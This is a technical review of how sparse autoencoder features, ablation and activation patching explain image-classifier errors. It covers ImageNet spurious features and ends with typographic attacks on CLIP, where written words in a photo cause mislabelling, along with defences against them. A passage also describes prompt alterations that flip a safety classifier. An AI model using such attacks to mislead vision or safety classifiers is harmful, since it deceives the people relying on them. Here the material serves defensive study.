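# Interpreting misclassifications in neural networks through sparse autoencoder features

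## How an error can be read in a network's features

A classifier misclassifies an input when it assigns it to the wrong class, as when an image-recognition network labels a photograph of a cat "dog". Noise, blur and other alterations of the input often cause such errors. An error rate shows how often a network makes them, but not what happened inside it on a given image. That is the subject of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define in *Unboxing the Black Box* as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

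Since about 2023, many researchers in this field have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a few active features out of a large set. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as fur or a snout. For a misclassified image, the list of active features suggests an explanation for the error. If a network labels a blurred photo of a cat "dog", and a feature that usually responds to dogs is near the top of the list, that feature may have caused the label. It may also be near the top because the blur removed the evidence for the cat and left the dog feature unchanged.

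Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. Reading the list is an observation, but deciding between the two explanations in the cat example requires another observation, an intervention, or both.

### Scores, neurons and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces one number per neuron, called its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, here called x. In most image classifiers the last layer is linear. It computes a score (a logit) for each class by taking a sum of the activations with fixed weights and adding a constant, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of an error is the score of the predicted wrong class minus the score of the true class. When a cat is mistaken for a dog, the margin is the dog score minus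 the cat score. This difference is positive when the model makes the error and negative when it is right.

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. This neuron's activity on a misclassified cat would be hard to interpret.

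One likely reason for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. In this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the effect in very small networks. When features are active often, a network with two dimensions represents only the two most important features, at right angles. When each of five features is absent 90% of the time, the network represents all five and arranges their directions as a pentagon.

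The price is interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives the usual definition: two features interfere when the inner product of their directions is not zero. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is about 0.31, and a fully active feature reads as a 0.31 activation of its neighbour even if that neighbour is absent. The network can afford this as long as few features are active at once. (Interference is also a suspected cause of errors, above all under adversarial perturbations.)

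### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo superposition by giving each feature a unit of its own. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a long list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

W, b and c are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and together these directions form the dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Their network processed text, but *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies nearly the same equations to a vision model.

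With so many directions available, an SAE could rebuild x in countless ways, most of them meaningless. A rule of sparsity narrows the choice. The older rule adds an L1 penalty to training, so that the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

where λ sets the cost of activity. The first term rewards a faithful copy and the second rewards silence. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise evade the cost with tiny activations and very long directions.

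The L1 rule pulls all activations towards zero, even those of features that are plainly present, and this side effect matters for errors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and use the TopK rule instead, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) had already tried TopK on handwritten digits and photographs of toys. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a recent variant throughout, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs during training and those above a fixed threshold afterwards.

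No SAE copies its input perfectly. Writing e for the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features fail to rebuild, gives an equation that holds exactly:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + e

The reconstruction error e is easy to forget, and it can be large. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in e. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

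*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an SAE can get a good average score by accurately copying one dominant component of the activations, which hides substantial error in everything else. It also finds that features with large effects often fail to reappear when the SAE is retrained from another random start. This is one of several reasons to doubt that features are real parts of the network.

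### The margin as a sum over features

Place the SAE on the activations that enter the linear final layer. Let u be the weights of the dog class minus the weights of the cat class, and let a be the difference between their constants. The margin m is then u·x + a. Substituting the equation for x gives

m = z₁(u·d₁) + z₂(u·d₂) + … + zₙ(u·dₙ) + u·e + K

with K = u·b + a. There is one term for each feature, one for the reconstruction error and a constant that is the same for every image. A feature's term is its activation times a fixed number, u·dᵢ, which measures how far its direction points towards "dog" and away from "cat". In what follows, the dog feature is one whose term is positive and the cat feature one whose term is negative. That is a claim about effect on the score, and it differs from the claim that a feature is active mainly on images of dogs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023),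 in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn: a "grass" feature may be strongly active and still do little for the label.

This decomposition shows unambiguously how much each feature contributed. *VisionLogic* (2025) calculates contributions to image classifiers' scores in the same way, but with neurons in place of SAE features. Several general methods estimate contributions in any network, either by removing a part or by using the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the main ones all give the same result when the model is linear. The decomposition does not apply quite as directly to language models, because a normalisation step usually rescales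 the whole vector before the final weights.

If P is the sum of the positive terms in the decomposition and N is the sum of the sizes of the negative terms, the margin is P − N, and the model errs exactly when P is greater than N. Saying that a misclassified image carried more evidence for the wrong class than for the right one therefore only restates that the model erred. The statement would also hold for a dictionary of random directions, because e includes whatever the directions miss. Comparing misclassified images with correctly classified ones does not help, because the misclassified group has a higher margin by selection, so some of its terms must be higher too. At the last layer, researchers can still discover which features account for the difference, how few they are, and whether the corruption changed them.

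At earlier layers, the score is no longer a sum of feature contributions, because later layers are not linear. Suppose a later unit computes the cat score as max(0, ears + whiskers − 1), and both features have activation 1. The score is 1. Removing either feature brings it to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole score and the two shares add up to 2. If the unit instead computes min(1, ears + whiskers), the score is again 1, but the unit is saturated, so removing either feature changes nothing and the gradient is zero for both.

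Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, gives each feature 0.5 in both cases, so the scores sum to the total effect. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) justifies the method as a remedy for gradients that are saturated at a single point, and *Decompose the model* (2024) extends it to measure the influence of a concept in one layer on concepts in later layers as well as on the class. These scores are estimates that depend on the path and the baseline. Fel and colleagues tested eight estimators at successive blocks of the image classifier ResNet50 and found them generally more faithful in later blocks. An SAE in an early layer may well contain the features in which an error began, but measuring their effect on the label requires gradients or interventions.

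### Four accounts of one error

Suppose a network labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat" but a corrupted copy "dog". There are at least four possible explanations. Features of the wrong class may have become more active (wrong-class activation). Features of the true class may have become less active (lost evidence). The cause may lie outside the dictionary, in e. Or the features may be right, but later layers may weigh them wrongly.

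A small example shows how the first three accounts differ. An SAE is just before the final layer, only two features matter, the constant is zero, and the SAE reconstructs the clean image perfectly. Three different corruptions, A, B and C, each change the network's prediction from cat to dog. The entries are contributions to the margin.

| | Clean image | Corruption A | Corruption B | Corruption C |
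|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat feature | −4 | −4 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Dog feature | +1 | +6 | +1 | +1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Margin | −3 | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Corruption A is an example of wrong-class activation, because the cat feature stays at full strength but the dog feature outweighs it. Corruption B is an example of lost evidence. The collapse of the cat feature caused the misclassification, while the dog feature still contributed +1, as it did when the network got the image right. In corruption C, the two features still favour the cat by 2 points, but the error term outweighs that margin.

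The corrupted images alone do not distinguish A from B, because in both the dog feature makes the largest contribution and favours the wrong label. Distinguishing them requires the clean pair, the unaltered version of the same input. Comparing the two versions cancels the constant, so the change in the margin is the sum of the changes in the terms. The change in the dog feature raises the margin by 5 under A, and the change in the cat feature raises it by 3.5 under B. Under C the margin also rises by 3.5, of which 2.5 comes from e and 1 from a weaker cat feature.

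*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also splits a difference in scores into contributions from concepts and a residual, but measures each concept against an artificial baseline on which the network is highly uncertain. That baseline is suited to explaining why an image received its label, but it does not isolate what the corruption changed. An ordinary photograph that a network misclassifies has no clean version to compare it with, which is one reason to study errors using noise and blur that the experimenter adds.

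The sparsity rule can make these accounts hard to tell apart. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that TopK couples the activations of different features, whereas a fixed threshold leaves them independent. Under TopK, a cat feature can therefore drop off the list because noise pushed other features above it, even though the cat's direction is still present in x. The table would then show lost evidence, but the missing part would have moved into the error term e, where it would still count for the cat. A sharp fall in a feature together with an opposite shift in e is a warning sign of this.

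The fourth account cannot explain any of these errors, because only fixed weights come after the SAE. It could apply only with an SAE in an earlier layer. There, the cat features might be as active as on the clean image and the dog features inactive, yet the network could still output "dog". The activations at that layer must still differ from those on the clean image, because identical activations would give identical scores. The difference might be a feature for graininess that belongs to neither class and makes later layers give less weight to the evidence for fur and whiskers.

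A plainer form of wrong weighing needs no corruption. Fel and colleagues show an orange that ResNet50 labelled "lemon" because of its peel texture. Oranges do have that texture, so the fault lies in how much it counted towards "lemon". (They found the texture with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older way of learning a dictionary, and not with an SAE.)

### Ablation, steering and activation patching

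Three kinds of intervention test such accounts. Ablation sets a feature to zero or to its average to see how the output changes. Steering scales a feature, or adds its direction to the activations, to change the output. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, for instance from the run on the clean image into the run on the corrupted one. The next table gives the resulting margins for the example, where a negative number means that the network has returned to "cat".

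| Change made to the corrupted run | Corruption A | Corruption B | Corruption C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Dog feature set to zero | −4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog feature restored to its clean value | −3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cat feature restored to its clean value | +2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Reconstruction error restored to its clean value | +2 | +0.5 | −2 |

Setting the dog feature to zero corrects all three errors, although only corruption A changed that feature. Ablation therefore shows only that the wrong label depended on the dog feature. Even the feature's ordinary contribution of +1 is enough to decide a close case.

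Steering the network by adding enough of the dog direction to the clean image's activations will make it output "dog". This shows that the direction can change the label, but doesn't establish whether it did so in a particular error.

Patching from the clean pair does distinguish between the accounts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions of patching. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. Under corruption A, both directions single out the dog feature. Copying its clean value into the corrupted run restores the correct classification, and copying its corrupted value into the clean run makes the network classify the cat as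 a dog.

Corruption C shows why it is worth patching in both directions. Restoring either the cat feature or the error term corrects the label. Copying only the corrupted cat feature into the clean run gives a margin of −2, and copying only the corrupted error term gives −0.5, so the misclassification appears only when both are corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate, in which the answer stays correct as long as one of the two components is clean. Corrupting them one at a time therefore identifies neither.

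*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count letters, measures a partial repair by dividing the change a patch causes by the full difference between the corrupted and clean results. By this measure, under corruption C, restoring the cat feature recovers 1 of 3.5 points, or 29%, and restoring the error term recovers 71%. These shares add up to 100% because the final layer is linear, but in earlier layers they may not.

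Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison on real models. They altered prompts to two language models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the underlying request, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence. They fitted a linear classifier to the SAE features of the clean prompts to judge whether requests were safe, froze it, and applied it to the altered prompts, where 4.2% to 9.5% of its decisions changed. For each prompt and type of alteration, they then chose about twenty features that had moved far and in a consistent direction. Resetting these features to their clean values on new alterations of the same type reversed about 72% of the classifier's errors in both models.

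The size of the movement alone correlated only weakly with the loss of margin, because a feature can change a great deal and have almost no effect on the decision. The clean margin, where each prompt started, mattered more. Ranking prompts by it separated those that failed repeatedly from the rest with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting the shift due to the selected features from the clean margin raised the AUROC to 0.935 for Gemma and 0.958 for Llama.

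This evidence is an incomplete test of the four accounts. Mei and Ma added the classifier, which is not the language model's final layer, and the restoration changed nothing in the language model. Because the classifier takes only SAE features as input, there is no error term, and a case like corruption C could not arise. Restoring twenty features at once reverses both rises in wrong-class features and falls in true-class ones, so the 72% does not support wrong-class activation over lost evidence as the explanation.

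Interventions inside a deep network can also give misleading results. Setting an activation to zero may give later layers a value that never occurs in normal use, which is why *reward-lens* (2026) treats zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Patching is less disruptive, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input also make a model behave abnormally. Other components may also compensate for an ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated component looked less important than it was.

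The margin has its own weakness as a measure, since it falls when the cat score rises or when the dog score drops. The network has usually given the wrong class a high score on a corrupted image, and almost any damage to the network will lower that score. An ablation that slightly damages the network can therefore look like a repair. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well as the difference between them.

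## ImageNet errors traced to single features or to the final layer

Researchers tried to trace errors to single features several years before they used SAEs for it, with the main papers appearing in 2021 and 2022. These papers mostly used the neurons just before a classifier's final layer as features, although many neurons are polysemantic. They studied errors on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Because these photographs had not been corrupted, there were no clean versions to compare them with, so the researchers needed another way to show that a feature mattered.

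### Setting one feature to zero

The image classifier ResNet-50 feeds 2,048 neurons into its final layer, which uses all of them for every class. That makes about two million weights, too many to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the neurons and fitted new final weights with the elastic net, a regression method that minimises

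prediction error + λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

where β stands for the weights, and λ and α are settings. The last term resembles the L1 penalty of an SAE, but it sets weights to zero and leaves the activations alone. A large λ removes every weight and a small one removes hardly any. Between these extremes, Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. For a standard ResNet-50, the new layer classified 72.24% of test images correctly, against 74.03% for the original. They found that 20 to 30 neurons per class could be enough.

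For each misclassified image, they then calculated a score for every neuron i:

γᵢ = (weight for the predicted class − weight for the true class) × activation

This is the neuron's term in the margin. There is no reconstruction error, because the neurons are themselves the activations. Wong and colleagues set the neuron with the highest γ to zero and checked whether the network then gave the true label. In their main text, they attribute over 30% of the sparse layer's ImageNet errors to a single neuron each. Their appendix gives a lower figure, 26% (5,673 errors), for a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to fool it.

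These percentages describe the refitted classifier and may not hold for the original one. With only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, the standard network's accuracy was 69.78% using the sparse layer and 58.46% using the original. Without those ten neurons, accuracy was 10.84% using the sparse layer and 55.22% using the original. The original layer's predictions depend on many neurons, so removing one probably repairs fewer errors.

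### What a repair proves

Setting a neuron to zero lowers the margin by exactly γ, so the true class overtakes the predicted one only if γ is greater than the margin. If a third class overtakes both, the error does not count as repaired. Whether the repair works thus depends on both how much the neuron contributed and how close the decision was. In the three invented errors below, the entries are contributions to the margin.

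| | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Neuron B | +1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Neuron C | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| All other neurons | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| Margin | +2.5 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Neurons whose removal repairs the error | A | A, B or C | None |

It is fair to attribute Error 1 to neuron A. In Error 2, the wrong class wins by a small margin, and removing any one of the three neurons repairs the error. The error needed all three, and A is only the largest contributor. A contributes as much to Error 3 as to Error 2, but removing any single neuron does not repair it. Counting the errors that removing one neuron repairs treats Errors 1 and 2 alike and leaves out Error 3, so the 30% partly measures how many errors had small margins.

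Wong and colleagues report only the effect of the top neuron, so their result doesn't show how many of the 5,673 errors had several possible repairs. Counting the neurons with a γ above the margin for each error would be an easy way to find out. A single such neuron would support attributing the error to it, whereas ten would suggest that the classification was close.

The repair also does not show that the neuron was unusually active, because removing a wrong-class feature can correct an error that came entirely from lost evidence, as in the earlier cat and dog example. It is also somewhat unclear what setting the neuron to zero does. Wong and colleagues standardise the neurons before fitting, so each has an average of zero. If the ablation uses the same scale, it sets the neuron to its average activation instead of removing it. That would be a better test of whether an abnormal activation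 mattered, though still not a comparison with the same image before the error.

### Whether the feature is really in the picture

A neuron might contribute to an error because it responds to something that is not in the image. To examine this, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers the photographs from 1,330 of the 5,673 repairable errors, without labels. Beside each photograph were two synthetic images, each optimised to activate one neuron strongly. One was for the neuron that most favoured the true class, and the other was for either the suspected neuron or a random one.

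The workers reported seeing the suspected neuron's pattern in 70.7% of the photographs, compared with 16.6% for a random neuron. They considered it a better match than the true-class pattern in 60.1% of them, compared with 10.6% for a random neuron.

So in most of these errors, the neuron probably responded to something that was in the picture, such as the peel of the orange that ResNet50 called a lemon. In those cases, the pattern counted too much towards the label, or there was too little evidence for the true class. Sometimes the fault may lie in the labels, because a network that confuses two overlapping classes has hardly misread the image. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that ImageNet has such classes, including "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "notebook" and "laptop".

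However, the comparison with random neurons is a weak control, because a neuron with the highest γ is usually strongly active and a random one usually isn't. The result confirms that the synthetic images depict what the neurons respond to, but an equally active neuron with no influence on the label might have matched just as often. The 70.7% also applies only to errors that a single removal had repaired, about a quarter of the total.

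Wong and colleagues found that the sparse layer confuses two classes more often when it uses more of the same neurons for both. For "pier" and "suspension bridge", it mislabels 16% of images in one direction and 24% in the other. A shared neuron can be active for good reason in both classes, and its effect on the margin between them then depends on the difference between its weights for the two classes.

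The paper's most direct causal evidence comes from edited photographs. Adding a chain-link fence to some images changed the sparse classifier's answer to "ballplayer", and adding water to others changed it to "snorkel". Each edited image differs from the unedited version only in the added pattern, so the pattern must have caused the change. The original final layer made the same mistakes in only some cases, which is another reason not to equate the two classifiers.

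### Core and spurious features

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls a feature core if it is part of the object, and spurious if it is not, like a fence in a picture of a ballplayer. To classify features, crowd workers looked at the images that most activated a neuron, with heatmaps of the responsible regions, and judged whether those regions showed the main object, a separate object or the background.

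Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended this work to all 1,000 classes, with five neurons for each. The workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one that responds to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "marmot".

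In an appendix, Singla and colleagues used these labels to study errors in 324 classes that had both core and spurious neurons. They compared the images that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to each class with the images of that class that it got right. In 84 classes, about a quarter of the total, the wrongly assigned images had higher average activation in the spurious neurons and lower average activation in the core ones, which is the clearest evidence for errors from spurious features. For example, the model classified a photograph of a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a feature for cloudy sky. In 17 classes, the core neurons were more active in the errors and the spurious ones less active. In the other 223, the two averages did not move in opposite directions.

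Part of this pattern follows from how the images were selected. A photograph without an airship should activate the airship's core neurons less than a photograph with one, so if the network still predicts "airship", the score must have come from something else. The finding is still informative, because the score could have come from any of the other 2,000 or so neurons instead of the few that people had marked as spurious. But Singla and colleagues measured only the predicted class's neurons and did not check whether the fireboat's own features were weak, so their comparison cannot separate activation of the wrong class's features from missing evidence for the correct class.

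Spurious features can also produce the right answer. In another of their examples, the network recognises a matchstick from its flame, although most of the stick lies outside the picture. Setting the flame neuron to zero might repair some errors and create new ones, which a count of repairs doesn't include.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested spurious features in two further ways that did not rely on single neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight for a class, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these weighted activations varied most across images of that class. The class score equals a constant plus the sum of the components' contributions. Two people inspected the leading components and agreed that 322 of them, across 233 classes, were spurious.

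They then searched nine million photographs for images that contained a spurious feature but not the object. Four classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" to photographs of bird feeders with no birds, even when bees, which have their own ImageNet class, sat on the feeder. The feeder alone is enough to produce the error. The researchers kept only photographs that the classifiers had mislabelled in this way, so the collection shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

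Their other test removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from every image, not just the misclassified ones. This made an adversarially trained ResNet-50 better at separating images of a class from images that contain only the class's spurious feature, raising the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.763. But accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, and in the more accurate networks it changed by at most 0.1 points. If these features had mainly caused errors on the test set, removing them should have raised accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the drop to classes such as "puck", where the object is often outside the cropped image and the network had used the surroundings to classify the image correctly.

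They also criticise using single neurons as features. For "hummingbird", the five neurons that the *Salient ImageNet* method selects respond to very similar images, and none of them reveals the feeder. Principal components are more varied because they are orthogonal, but this also means there can be no more of them than there are neurons, so unlike an SAE they cannot undo superposition.

### Encoder errors and final-layer errors

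If a feature was in the picture but counted too much, the fault lies in the final weights. More recently, in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to locate that fault without naming a feature first. They examined a smaller network, ResNet18, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and called everything before its final layer the encoder. To judge the encoder's output, they used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space and classifies an image by finding the most similar caption.

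The method works as follows:

1. Fit a linear map from the encoder's 512 activations to CLIP's representation of the same images.
2. Take an image that ResNet18 misclassifies but CLIP gets right.
3. Pass ResNet18's activations through the map and let CLIP classify the result.
4. If CLIP now gives the wrong class, record an encoder error. If it gives the right one, record a final-layer error.

ResNet18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of these correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of the 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the final layer. In one final-layer error, ResNet18 classified a ship as "dog", but CLIP recognised the ship from ResNet18's activations.

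In such cases the activations just before the final layer still contained the evidence for the right answer. This doesn't quite show that the final layer is faulty. The map is linear, and so, in effect, is CLIP's choice of caption, so the method compares the final layer with another linear classifier on the same activations. The sample contains only images that the final layer got wrong, and almost any reasonable alternative would get some of those right. It might also fail on other images that ResNet18 classifies correctly.

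To validate the method, the researchers damaged the network on purpose by randomising a few weights in a known place.

| Place of the damage | Encoder errors | Final-layer errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Final layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method located the damage correctly in the second and third rows. In the last row, it assigned 72% of the errors to the final layer although the damage was in the encoder, which Hu and colleagues call surprising. Some of the original 84 errors assigned to the final layer may therefore also have begun earlier in the network.

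To find out which concepts were involved, Hu and colleagues used CLIP to compare 18 of them in pairs. For each image, they checked whether the mapped activations were closer to, for example, "wheels" than to "wings". They made heatmaps of the share of images for which each comparison held, one for correctly classified trucks and one for misclassified trucks, and took the absolute difference in each cell. For encoder errors, the largest differences mostly involved wheels and text. For final-layer errors, nearly all the comparisons relevant to trucks stayed about the same.

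The absolute difference removes the sign, so the map alone does not show whether a comparison held more or less often in the errors. Even the sign would not show whether "wheels" ranked below "wings" because the evidence for wheels fell or because the evidence for wings rose.

The samples are also very small, with 8 encoder errors and 14 final-layer errors among the trucks, so one image changes a share in the encoder group by 0.125. The average difference was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for final-layer errors, a ratio of about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a ratio of about 1.3, because smaller groups vary more. Some further difference is almost guaranteed, because encoder errors are defined as those in which the mapped activations mislead CLIP.

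None of these errors involved a corrupted image. Hu and colleagues also applied the method to adversarial images and attributed 93% of the errors from one attack to the encoder. Noise and blur are harder to study with this method because it requires CLIP itself to classify the altered image correctly. The version they used classified images with altered brightness correctly only 14.8% of the time.

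## Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP, which Hu and colleagues used to judge another network's errors, is itself prone to misclassifying images because of words written in them. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) gives an example in which CLIP labels a photograph of a dog "mouse" when the dog wears a yellow tag with that word on it. Goh and colleagues described this weakness in 2021, and researchers call the deliberate use of it a typographic attack. This kind of error is the clearest candidate for wrong-class activation, because the name of the wrong class is written in the picture.

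CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs are vectors of the same length. Its training data were about 400 million images with captions, and training moved the vector of each image towards that of its own caption. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. If x is the image vector, and w₁ and w₂ are the caption vectors for "mouse" and "dog", scaled to length 1, the margin is

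m = (w₁ − w₂)·x / ‖x‖

The captions therefore serve as the weights of a final layer. Dividing by the length of x changes the margin's size but not its sign.

Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the image, which is probably how CLIP learned to read. As a result, CLIP can embed both a photograph of a mouse and a photograph of the word "mouse" close to the caption "a photo of a mouse".

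Azuma and Matsui's remedy, Defense-Prefix, changes only the captions, by placing one learned word vector before every class name. They train this vector to produce correct labels on images with misleading words, while penalising changes in the output on the original images. On three sets of real photographs with misleading words, average accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. The image vectors were the same with and without the prefix, so for many of the misclassified photographs they must still have contained evidence for the object, though the misleading words may have weakened it.

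### Suppressing the features that text activates

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, changed the image encoder's activations and left the captions unchanged. Their experiment comes close to a direct test of wrong-class activation because it uses an SAE and pairs of clean and altered images, although the alteration is a word rather than noise.

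The encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and its final value determines the image vector. At the last layer, each token has 768 numbers, from which the SAE computes 49,152 features. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take the images of ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and make a second copy of each with misleading text on it.
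2. Average the activation of every feature over the originals and over the copies.
3. Select the features whose average is at least 1 higher with text.
4. Add every feature whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected feature.
5. Set all these features to zero and let CLIP classify new images.

Joseph and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying several values on validation images. They ended up with 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Suppressing these lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points.

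Step 4 is meant to catch text features that step 3 missed, but its threshold of 0.2 is low. Neighbouring features in the earlier toy model's pentagon have a higher overlap, 0.31. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never reach 0.2, so the added features are probably related to the selected ones in some way, but they may not be text features.

The test images were photographs of objects with misleading words, mostly on sticky notes. They came from three sets: RTA-100 (1,000 images), PAINT (110), and one by Materzyńska and colleagues (171). The table shows the share of images that CLIP classified correctly.

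| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SAE features suppressed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

On the Materzyńska set, suppression reduced the error rate from 46% to 21%. The rate fell only from 34% to 28% on RTA-100 and from 37% to 33% on PAINT. The improvement on PAINT means that about four more photographs were classified correctly, and the SAE beat Defense-Prefix there by about one photograph.

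It is unclear why the gains on these two sets are so small. The table doesn't give CLIP's accuracy on the same objects without the notes, or show how often the wrong answer was the written word. If CLIP would misclassify a quarter of the RTA-100 objects even without the notes, suppression has corrected most of the errors that the text caused. If CLIP would recognise nearly all of them, most of the text's effect must pass through features that the procedure did not select, or through the reconstruction error. The procedure also selected features using computer-generated text, so it may have missed some that respond to handwriting.

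Defense-Prefix changes the label text that CLIP compares with the image, yet it reaches almost the same accuracy as the other defence on both sets, and combining the two adds nothing. This suggests that many of the remaining errors have little to do with written words in the images. Azuma and Matsui started from a lower accuracy with an undefended CLIP of the same size, 47% on RTA-100 and 50% on PAINT. The prefix gained 11 and 14 points in their tests, compared with 7 and 3 in Joseph and colleagues' tests. Joseph and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from different model weights or a different list of candidate labels. Either way, a model that starts with higher accuracy probably has fewer text errors left to fix.

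The experiment also lacks a control. Joseph and colleagues suppressed random features in two other tasks, with almost no effect, but report no such comparison for text.

### The attention heads that carry the word

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where information about written text enters the class token. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that copy information between tokens, and did not use an SAE or any other dictionary.

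They first trained linear classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually across layers. Word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network, to over 99% at the last layer in every model they tested.

Hufe and colleagues then measured, for each head, how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on patches with text. In the smallest model, only a few heads stood out, all in the second half of the model. Starting with the head that had the highest share, they silenced each head that improved accuracy on images with added words when its contribution to the class token was set to zero. They stopped before accuracy on the original images dropped by a full point. They silenced 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% of the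 heads in any model.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. For the last column, Hufe and colleagues left the model unchanged, located the added words with a text detector, and blurred them.

| Model, from small to large | Original images | Words added | Words added, heads silenced | Words added, then blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
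| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

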